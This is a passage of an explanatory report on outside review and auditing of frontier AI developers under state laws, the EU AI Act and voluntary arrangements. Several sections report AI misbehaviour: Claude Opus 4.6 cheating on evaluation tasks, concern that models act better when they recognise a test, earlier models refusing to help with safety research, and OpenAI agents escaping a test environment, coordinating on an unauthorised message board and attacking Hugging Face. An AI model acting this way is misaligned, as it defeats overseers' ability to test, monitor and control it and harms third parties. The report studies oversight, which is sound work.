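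The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* leaves the developer to choose and pay the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. But the developer can still look for a more lenient auditor the next year.

The auditor is entitled to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the job, though the developer can insist on review at its own offices and restrict note-taking. The Act does not mention testing the model itself. An auditor could argue that judging a claim about safeguards requires trying them, but a developer might reply that "materials" means documents.

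The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can also request access, but they are entitled only to a version from which the developer has removed trade secrets and sensitive security details.

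For the chatbot, the audit would mainly show whether the developer had followed its own testing policy. The auditor also checks compliance with the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who found that the safeguards failed could report a likely breach of that ban. The developer would have to publish this finding, subject to redaction, but the finding would not be binding, and the Act does not require the developer to adopt the auditor's recommendations.

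A developer that refuses an audit faces the same penalties as in New York, up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. A rich developer with something to hide might prefer paying the penalty to being audited, although an open refusal would attract attention.

TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards or certifications. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. TechNet's objection has merit, because the Act directs auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for AI assessment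 as still nascent. Even without a national standard, though, an auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised in its framework.

The state laws may also face a federal challenge. FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI* reports that in December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to contest state AI laws in court.

### The European Union

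The EU AI Act gives a regulator the strongest powers over developers' claims. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Its code of practice offers one way to show compliance. Developers that sign the code must send the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

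The code also commits signatories to using independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. A developer can refuse to sign the code, but it must then show in some other way that it obeys the Act.

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can evaluate a model itself if the developer's information is not enough or if the Office needs to investigate a serious risk. It can demand access to the model and appoint independent experts, so the developer does not choose its reviewer. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information. It can also require the developer to restrict a model or take it off the European market. The EU's Court of Justice can review the fines.

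The largest fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, 3% would be $300 million, a hundred times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

| Arrangement | Can the developer decline outside review? | Who decides whether it broke the rules? | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private evaluation | Yes | Nobody, unless the contract provides for it | Whatever the contract provides |
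| US testing before release | Yes | Nobody | None |
| White House accord | Yes | Nobody outside the company | None |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but it must describe its use of third parties | A court, if the attorney general sues | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, but it must describe its use of third parties | A court, if the attorney general sues | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
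| Illinois's SB 315 | Not from 2028 | A court, if the attorney general sues | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Not if the AI Office demands access | The Commission, with review by the EU's Court of Justice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

### What developers have promised

Since the state laws penalise developers for breaking their own frameworks, the laws' effect depends heavily on what those frameworks contain. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

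The median score for risk governance, which includes audit and board oversight, was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, in which a company's own staff independently check its controls. The accord's second layer should add a similar check at any signatory that lacks one.

Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments were weaker in later versions, without a clear justification. They doubt that outsiders could tell whether a company had kept such vague promises, and they say it is legally unclear what would count as a violation under California's law.

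Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, and a developer may do more than it promises, so low scores do not prove that the companies are careless. The scores also depend partly on judgment. They are a year old, and California requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, so some of the frameworks have probably changed since.

### Can anyone rule that a safety claim is false?

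METR can publish its doubts about a developer's safety claim if its agreement allows. An auditor under the accord can report doubts to the board, and an auditor in Illinois can include them in a report that the developer must publish in part. None of these findings binds the developer.

Courts can make binding decisions about some claims. If the attorney general of California or Illinois sued over the claim about biological weapons, a judge could find it materially false and impose a penalty. General laws against deceptive advertising and securities fraud might also apply. If the developer had repeated a misleading claim to the AI Office, the European Commission could fine the developer.

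Evaluators and members of the public cannot ask any specialist body for a binding ruling on whether an AI developer's safety claim is true. Under the AI safety laws of California and Illinois, only the state attorney general can seek penalties for a false claim. An American company that doubts a rival's advertisement can at least take it to the National Advertising Division, whose decisions are not binding but often lead to changes.

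Even a lawsuit might not establish whether the chatbot is safe. If the developer had tested its safeguards honestly but missed a serious weakness, it could argue that its claim was reasonable and made in good faith. A judge who agreed could dismiss the case without deciding whether the claim was true.

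## How have AI developers responded to outside review?

Few outside findings bind AI developers, so a developer that gets a bad review can correct its claim, dispute the finding, change the terms for the next reviewer or do nothing. Most documented cases date from 2025 and 2026 and involve Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Anthropic corrects its risk reports

The most detailed record comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR (2025) published the first review, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, in October 2025. In the second, METR examined whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work in ways that contribute to a later disaster, for example by hiding weaknesses in code.

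Anthropic gave METR its unredacted sabotage risk report on 11 February 2026 and answered questions on more than two dozen points. METR sent a draft review two weeks later, and Anthropic had revised its report by 3 March. METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones because of the revision, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had mainly considered bad goals a model might pick up through reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), although other stages of training could also produce them.

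METR's main objection remained. Anthropic had tested the model in simulated scenarios, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. METR also listed misbehaviour that made it doubt the tests had caught everything. On its own tasks, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it hadn't checked the two models in the same way. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

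The third review was harsher. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research, and its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have given the most reassuring answer.

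Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. In March, METR said that this somewhat overstated the results. During the next review, it learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) said Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

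METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the months people had used the model without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of science. A reviewer working before the model's release would not have had the evidence from those months of use.

In the updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR assumed that Anthropic would correct the survey result and one smaller overstatement, but still found the evidence inadequate.

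In these reviews, Anthropic changed its reports, which is easier than changing its practices. METR also recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, a programming tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. That would take more work than rewriting a paragraph, so it would be a better test of how seriously the company takes its reviewers.

Less is public about reviews by government testers. Anthropic wrote in its sabotage report that earlier models had sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, especially in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, and that Opus 4.6 was much better. The institute's finding may have prompted the improvement, but Anthropic explained the cause only to METR, in private.

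### Who controls what reviewers publish?

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's March and May reviews but didn't. The only redaction it obtained was to reword one minor point about how it had trained Opus 4.6. It also let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so people would probably have noticed if one had never appeared.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then invited two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and took no payment. OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts. The investigators found that about 1,200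 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that around 700 of these joined the attack.

OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This scope excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own inquiry and its plans to prevent another attack. The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. They say that, apart from cases they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments.

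OpenAI says the outside assessment informed its own analysis, and Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent. But a reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* accused OpenAI of demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. Both views have some merit. The investigators published embarrassing findings within seven weeks of the attack, but they could not tell the public whether OpenAI's remedies would work, because nobody had asked them to check.

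In October 2026 Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak. Anthropic then gave up its veto over METR's findings. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

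| Review | What the reviewers received | The developer's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on sabotage by Opus 4.6, March 2026 | The unredacted report and answers to questions | Redactions and a general veto |
| METR on automated research, May 2026 | A non-public supplement and answers to questions | Redactions and a general veto |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | Six days on site and over a thousand transcripts | Redactions, except about scope and terms |
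| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Access similar to an employee's | Narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |

METR had also run a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI that companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the companies had no approval rights over its industry-wide findings, but warns that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

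Anthropic's new terms do not cover every reviewer. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, still needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may relax this requirement after the review.

### Meta and xAI respond to the European code

In July 2025, Meta declined to sign any part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits signatories to independent outside evaluation of their riskiest models. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. The European Commission replied that companies that didn't sign might face closer scrutiny.

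Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It objected that other parts of the AI Act and the code would harm innovation, and called the copyright rules an overreach. This resembles a state's reservation to a treaty, but the parts xAI rejected had little to do with outside review, since the commitment to use outside evaluators is in the chapter it signed. On paper, xAI accepted more review than Meta, which did not sign the code.

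Meta later took part in METR's pilot, so its refusal doesn't show that it rejects all outside assessment either. A company may welcome a reviewer whose findings have no legal effect but avoid a commitment that a regulator could use against it.

### Anthropic rewrites its pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, committed the company to reducing the risks from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. If Anthropic could not make a model safe enough, it would have to stop. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and makes no unconditional promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations.

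Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on every developer, so if one paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems. The Anthropic employee who led the policy's rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. The employee concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was making commitments it could not later undo ("binding ourselves to the mast"), and holds the company responsible for that impression.

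This argument is reasonable if a pause by one company would achieve little, but every developer can make it, and if they all do, none will pause. The policy still commits Anthropic to delaying development in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to match it. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. With Google and OpenAI close behind it, the first may never apply. The policy says Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances, but doesn't require it to.

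Under the same policy, a third party will review Anthropic's "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes" each year. The reviewer would check, for example, that Anthropic published its risk reports on time, but not whether the reports were right about the danger. The policy has separate rules for substantive reviews of the risk reports. Those reviewers assess the evidence and reasoning, say where they disagree, and judge whether Anthropic has redacted too much. They may publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

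Anthropic must commission a substantive review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, asks for one, though that review can be private. Otherwise, it must commission one only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research appears to have doubled the pace of progress. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, calls this a very high bar. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has reached it, much as some governments decide whether their own reservations apply.

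In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request a review and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The blogger thezvi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested a review for the August risk report when it came out, and thought it should do so next time.

In July Anthropic stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance receive a completely unredacted report, and now requires only that at least 200 employees do. It said some information was too sensitive to share more widely as the company grew. But the employees who receive the unredacted report are also meant to notice when the public version hides too much, so fewer people can now make that check.

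### A watchdog accuses OpenAI of breaking California's law

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and rated it a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against deception and sabotage of safety research for a model with this rating, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

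OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had concluded from tests and the judgment of its internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and was relying on approximate tests.

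Critics questioned both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, the top lawyer at Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, thought the framework was unambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on tests of autonomous work. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. OpenAI instead explained its reading in the safety report released with the new model, so outsiders had no chance to object beforehand.

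California's attorney general decides whether to seek a penalty. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If the attorney general sued, a court could decide what the framework required. Without a lawsuit, that interpretation is left to OpenAI, which also wrote the rule and ran the tests that determined whether it applied.

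### The government suspends Claude Fable 5

The strongest outside intervention so far came from the US government. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the government imposed export controls on that model and on Claude Mythos 5, citing national security. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers.

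Anthropic said the government had given no details of its concerns. It believed that the cause was a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that someone had demonstrated to officials. iDNES.cz's *Vláda USA nařídila Anthropicu pozastavit přístup k modelům Fable 5*, a Czech news report, gives its objections:

- The demonstration exploited a few minor weaknesses that were already known, and other public models had them too, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.
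- In the only specific example the government provided, someone had asked the model to read a piece of source code and fix its bugs.
- The US government, Britain's AI institute and others had helped to test Fable 5 for thousands of hours, and nobody had found a jailbreak that worked across the board.
- If regulators applied the same standard to everyone, no leading developer could release a new model.

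*US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate but also described it as a misunderstanding it was trying to resolve. By 24 June the government faced a lawsuit over its restrictions on foreign access (Hale, 2026, *'Way out of line'*). A week later the Commerce Department agreed to lift the controls, and Anthropic prepared to reactivate the models (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*).

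This outcome may mean that Anthropic was right, that its new safeguards satisfied the officials, or that the officials yielded to pressure. Only Anthropic described the evidence in any detail, so its claim that the problem was minor is hard to test. Still, it immediately obeyed an order it considered wrong, at great commercial cost. No developer has done that in response to a voluntary review. Unlike ignoring METR, defying the Commerce Department could have brought legal penalties.

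### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on AI safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Three weeks before the firings, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to give outside evaluators more access.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In an early statement to The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it said they had mishandled information "outside established company procedures". The newspaper's sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside safety organisation, but OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond that. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety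 concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

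The two accounts may partly agree on what happened. An employee whose job is to help investigators could share something useful that company policy forbids him to share. Neither side has published what the researchers disclosed or what OpenAI had authorised, which one would need to know to judge whether the dismissals were fair. OpenAI's critics can point to the timing and the lack of written reasons. But a company may have legal grounds for not discussing former employees in detail, so its silence is weak evidence of a pretext.

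The dismissals could weaken outside review even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An investigator with six days on site depends on employees to explain the company's systems and find the right records. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups. OpenAI replied that it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was still committed to outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak fears that OpenAI will use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. On 14 October METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private.

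Critics have accused OpenAI of pressuring outsiders with the subpoenas it served on Encode and the Midas Project in 2025. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said OpenAI demanded all the group's communications with journalists, among others. Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, said the subpoenas were part of the company's legal dispute with Elon Musk and were meant to reveal conflicts of interest or links to competitors (The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*). The subpoenas came before the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, so they can't have been retaliation for it.

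### How much of a pattern is there?

These dozen or so episodes give some support to the idea that developers correct their documents more readily than they change their plans, though the parties dispute the facts or the motives in several of them. Anthropic fixed many small problems in its reports but disputed the order that took its best models off the market. One would expect the same if METR's corrections were right and the government's order was mistaken, so the contrast is weak evidence about Anthropic's attitude to criticism.

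A bigger gap in the evidence is that nobody knows how a developer would respond if a voluntary reviewer said a model was too dangerous to release. This is because METR has never said in a published review that Anthropic's main conclusion was wrong. METR has a rating for problems serious enough to make it significantly disagree with a report's key conclusion, but did not use it in either of its 2026 reviews.

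Published reviews may also be an unrepresentative sample. If outsiders write ten reviews, seven of them favourable, and developers veto two of the unfavourable ones, the public sees eight reviews, of which 88% are favourable, although the true share is 70%. There is no sign that Anthropic suppressed a METR review, but if a company kept its reviews secret, the public might never learn of a veto.

Anthropic and OpenAI probably appear so often partly because they allow outside review. Their reviewers can describe flawed surveys and narrow terms of access, but reviewers have little to criticise when a developer gives them no access at all. Comparing companies by their number of known disputes would therefore favour the most secretive ones.

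Silent refusals are the hardest to count. An evaluator that asks for access and gets no reply has no findings to publish, and may not mention the request publicly in the hope of a better answer next time. A developer can also let an agreement expire without announcing it. Under METR's October proposals, reviewers would disclose the limits on their access, but those disclosures would not cover reviews that developers never allowed to begin.

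## How could AI safety review be designed to survive an unwelcome finding?

A developer that dislikes a reviewer's finding can dismiss the reviewer, keep the report secret, narrow the next review or let the contract run out. Better contracts and laws can block each of these responses. But a developer that is free to refuse review has less reason to agree to one it can't control.

### Who appoints and pays the reviewer?

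Brundage and colleagues report that AI evaluators get most of their funding from philanthropy and developers. A contract can make the fee independent of the result, but the evaluator may still want more work from the developer or access to its next model. Brundage and colleagues recommend that reviewers avoid depending on any one client for a large share of their income, which in other fields often means more than 10% or 15%. They concede that such a low limit may be impractical in AI. A firm paid equally by five leading developers, and by nobody else, would get 20% of its income from each.

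*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the reviewers. If each developer contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, the largest would each pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund would also rotate reviewers and give them a protected way to report interference.

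This is close to the system that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest, but factories there had to use the auditors they were assigned. Developers could stop contributing to a voluntary fund, much as Meta considered ending its support for the Oversight Board. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund. The forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate", which suggests its members would rather decide case by case.

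A government could make the payments compulsory, or insurers could hire the reviewers. Brundage and colleagues list both options but recommend neither, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

### A fault in month three

Suppose a developer hires a reviewer for a year from 1 January to test the safeguards on a chatbot it plans to release in May. In late March the reviewer finds a simple trick that gets the chatbot to help with biological weapons. What happens next depends on the contract.

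| Date | Immediate termination, confidential findings | Six months' notice, guaranteed publication |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | The reviewer tells the developer about the fault | The reviewer tells the developer about the fault |
| 31 March | The developer ends the contract, and the reviewer loses access that day | The developer gives notice, but the reviewer keeps access until 30 September |
| April | Nobody outside the company checks how serious the fault is | The reviewer repeats the tests and sends the developer a draft report |
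| May | The developer releases the chatbot and truthfully says that outsiders tested it | The developer has to decide whether to release the chatbot, knowing that a report is coming |
| 30 June | The public hears nothing | The reviewer publishes the finding without explaining the trick |
| July | A new reviewer starts work, with biological weapons outside its scope | The reviewer tests the developer's repair |
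| 30 September | Customers still don't know about the fault | The reviewer publishes the second result and leaves |

Under the stronger contract, the developer can still dismiss the reviewer and release the chatbot without fixing the fault, but it can't do so secretly. Each of the two protections would be much weaker alone. Without notice, the reviewer would have only a few days of evidence to publish, which the developer could reject as preliminary. Notice would give the reviewer time to confirm the fault, but it would have to keep quiet about it unless it also had the right to publish.

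The contract would also have to protect the quality of access. Brundage and colleagues describe developers limiting evaluators to very few queries or changing a model halfway through a test. A developer that had given notice could do the same on purpose. The contract could guarantee a minimum number of queries and an unchanged copy of the model. It could also name an arbitrator in advance, since a small non-profit might not be able to afford to sue a rich client.

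Publishing a finding immediately could be dangerous if criminals could use the fault before the developer repaired it. A delay is reasonable, but it needs a fixed limit, because if the reviewer had to wait for a repair, the developer could keep the finding secret by never making one.

Evaluators can also insist on better terms. SecureBio applies its own principles to every assessment, building on AEF-1, a standard from a forum that several evaluators founded in December 2025. The standard covers disclosure of limits on access and publication, among other things. Developers that want a respected evaluator have few to choose from, so a common standard gives evaluators some bargaining power. But SecureBio still needs Anthropic's approval to publish its current review.

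### Limits on changing the scope

The reviewer who starts in July could honestly report finding no serious faults, because nobody asked about biological weapons. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake a narrow finding for a broad endorsement. (Her company sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but the point is sound.)

Brundage and colleagues want the report to list everything the review excluded, and why. They suggest that reviewers write down their tests and the criteria for passing before they see any results, so that neither side can redefine success afterwards. But they also want reviewers to be free to follow up unexpected problems. A contract could allow both by letting the reviewer add tests during the review while forbidding the developer to remove any.

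### Can the developer appeal?

Rules that protect reviewers from dismissal protect bad reviewers as well as good ones. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it is to build AI tests that reliably measure what the assessor intends. A mistaken report of a serious fault could badly harm a developer, so the developer needs some way to contest it.

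Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies set opportunities to correct factual errors and respond to preliminary conclusions. The final record would include the company's objections where appropriate, and an arbitrator could settle remaining disputes without seriously delaying the audit. In the example, the developer could object to the draft in April or May, but the reviewer would still publish on 30 June, with the objections attached.

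### Who else relies on the finding?

A developer can ignore a published report more easily if nobody else acts on it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments should require audits before buying AI for uses such as health and defence. Insurers could charge more after a bad finding, and regulators could investigate.

Silent exits would also be easier to spot if these reports had regular buyers. Desai describes a new scheme from the accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC that combines a standard security audit with quarterly tests of AI agents. A customer who expects new results each quarter would probably notice if they stopped.

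The drawback of having customers rely on safety reviews is that developers will try harder to influence the findings. If a clean report is worth a billion-dollar contract, the developer has more reason to look for a lenient reviewer. Customer reliance therefore works best when someone independent of the developer appoints the reviewer.

### Licensed verifiers and legal protection

One group of proposals would have the government license private reviewers, usually called independent verification organisations. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version in which several licensed bodies would compete to certify developers. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits for damages over customers' misuse of its models, such as using a chatbot to commit fraud. A developer that left the scheme would presumably lose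 this protection, which would give it a reason to stay.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks this would create a race to the bottom. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026), he compares the verifiers to the credit-rating agencies that competed to approve risky securities before the 2008 financial crisis. He adds that legal protection would encourage developers to do whatever earned the certificate and neglect other ways of reducing risk. The government could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers, but he argues that doing so would require the expertise it was trying to avoid building.

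That last objection is somewhat too strong, because checking a sample of reviews takes fewer experts than supervising every developer directly. Gujarat's inspectors re-checked only a fifth of the pollution readings. But they could measure the same smoke and waste water again, whereas two competent teams can test an AI model and disagree about what the results mean.

SB 813, a California bill on this kind of verification, became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The bill changed a lot before it passed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a version that gave developers immunity from civil suits over harm caused by certified models. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a January 2026 version with a state commission on AI standards and safety. LegiScan's *Independent verification organizations* (2026) records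 that on 30 August the Assembly passed the bill by 67 to 6 and the Senate by 39 to 0, although Weil had written in July that it had failed. MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026) calls it the first framework of its kind in the country. Criticism of the immunity in the 2025 version does not necessarily apply to the final law.

Other states are trying the idea. Weil reports that Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model.

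### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require outside review of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department.

Several of the bill's rules would help an unwelcome finding survive:

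- The verifier sends each report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.
- The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days, and officials can ask the department to review the redactions.
- A verifier that no longer stands by an earlier favourable finding must report this within seven days.
- If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier has 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary, who can suspend it.

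The bill also gives verifiers a reason to be frank. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to lack adequate protection against catastrophe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make.

But the bill's section on verifiers has no rule against dismissing one. Suppose the fault in the example was serious but posed no imminent danger, and the verifier's first report was not due until June. The developer could replace the verifier in April. It would have to hire another licensed verifier. The department could order a special assessment, but only if officials suspected that something was wrong. The first verifier could protect its finding by reporting immediately, since the bill lets verifiers report more often than every six months. A simpler solution would be to copy the American rule for financial auditors,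 under which a company must announce a dismissal and publish the old auditor's response.

The bill protects verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. This might encourage them to take on risky models, but it seems to protect a verifier that was too lenient better than one that was too harsh. Brundage and colleagues worry that a developer could sue after an honest report hurts its share price, and the immunity does not clearly cover that case.

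Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes licensed verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill requires the developer to explain how it will respond to the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. It does not clearly require the developer to do more after that, though the department's rules might.

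The bill's procedure for suspending a model is fairer to developers than what happened in June 2026, when Anthropic said officials gave it no details of their concerns about Claude Fable 5. The commerce secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The developer could see the government's evidence, get a decision within 30 days of requesting a hearing, and challenge a final order in court. The government could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure, but a future administration might still use export controls and cite some other danger.

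LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists H.R. 9925 as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received the bill on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined AI package could be ready for a vote in December.

The bill would also override state laws that impose duties on developers in this area, including Illinois's compulsory audit. Overriding state laws was the most controversial part of the package the bill came from. Some critics also dislike the reviews themselves, and one complained of an "aggressive auditing regime" in the earlier draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

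### Mandatory insurance

Weil would rather require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that missed the fault in the example might have to pay the victims, so it would have a reason to look for faults and demand repairs before renewing the policy. It could employ the same experts a verifier would, or hire an independent firm. Weil's precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation that began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when faulty wiring burned buildings down.

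The main weakness is that an insurer can't lose more than it has. Imagine an insurer with $10 billion in capital and a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The average damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's average loss is only $1 million, because it would go bankrupt before it had paid everyone. It would therefore take account of only about 1% of the danger.

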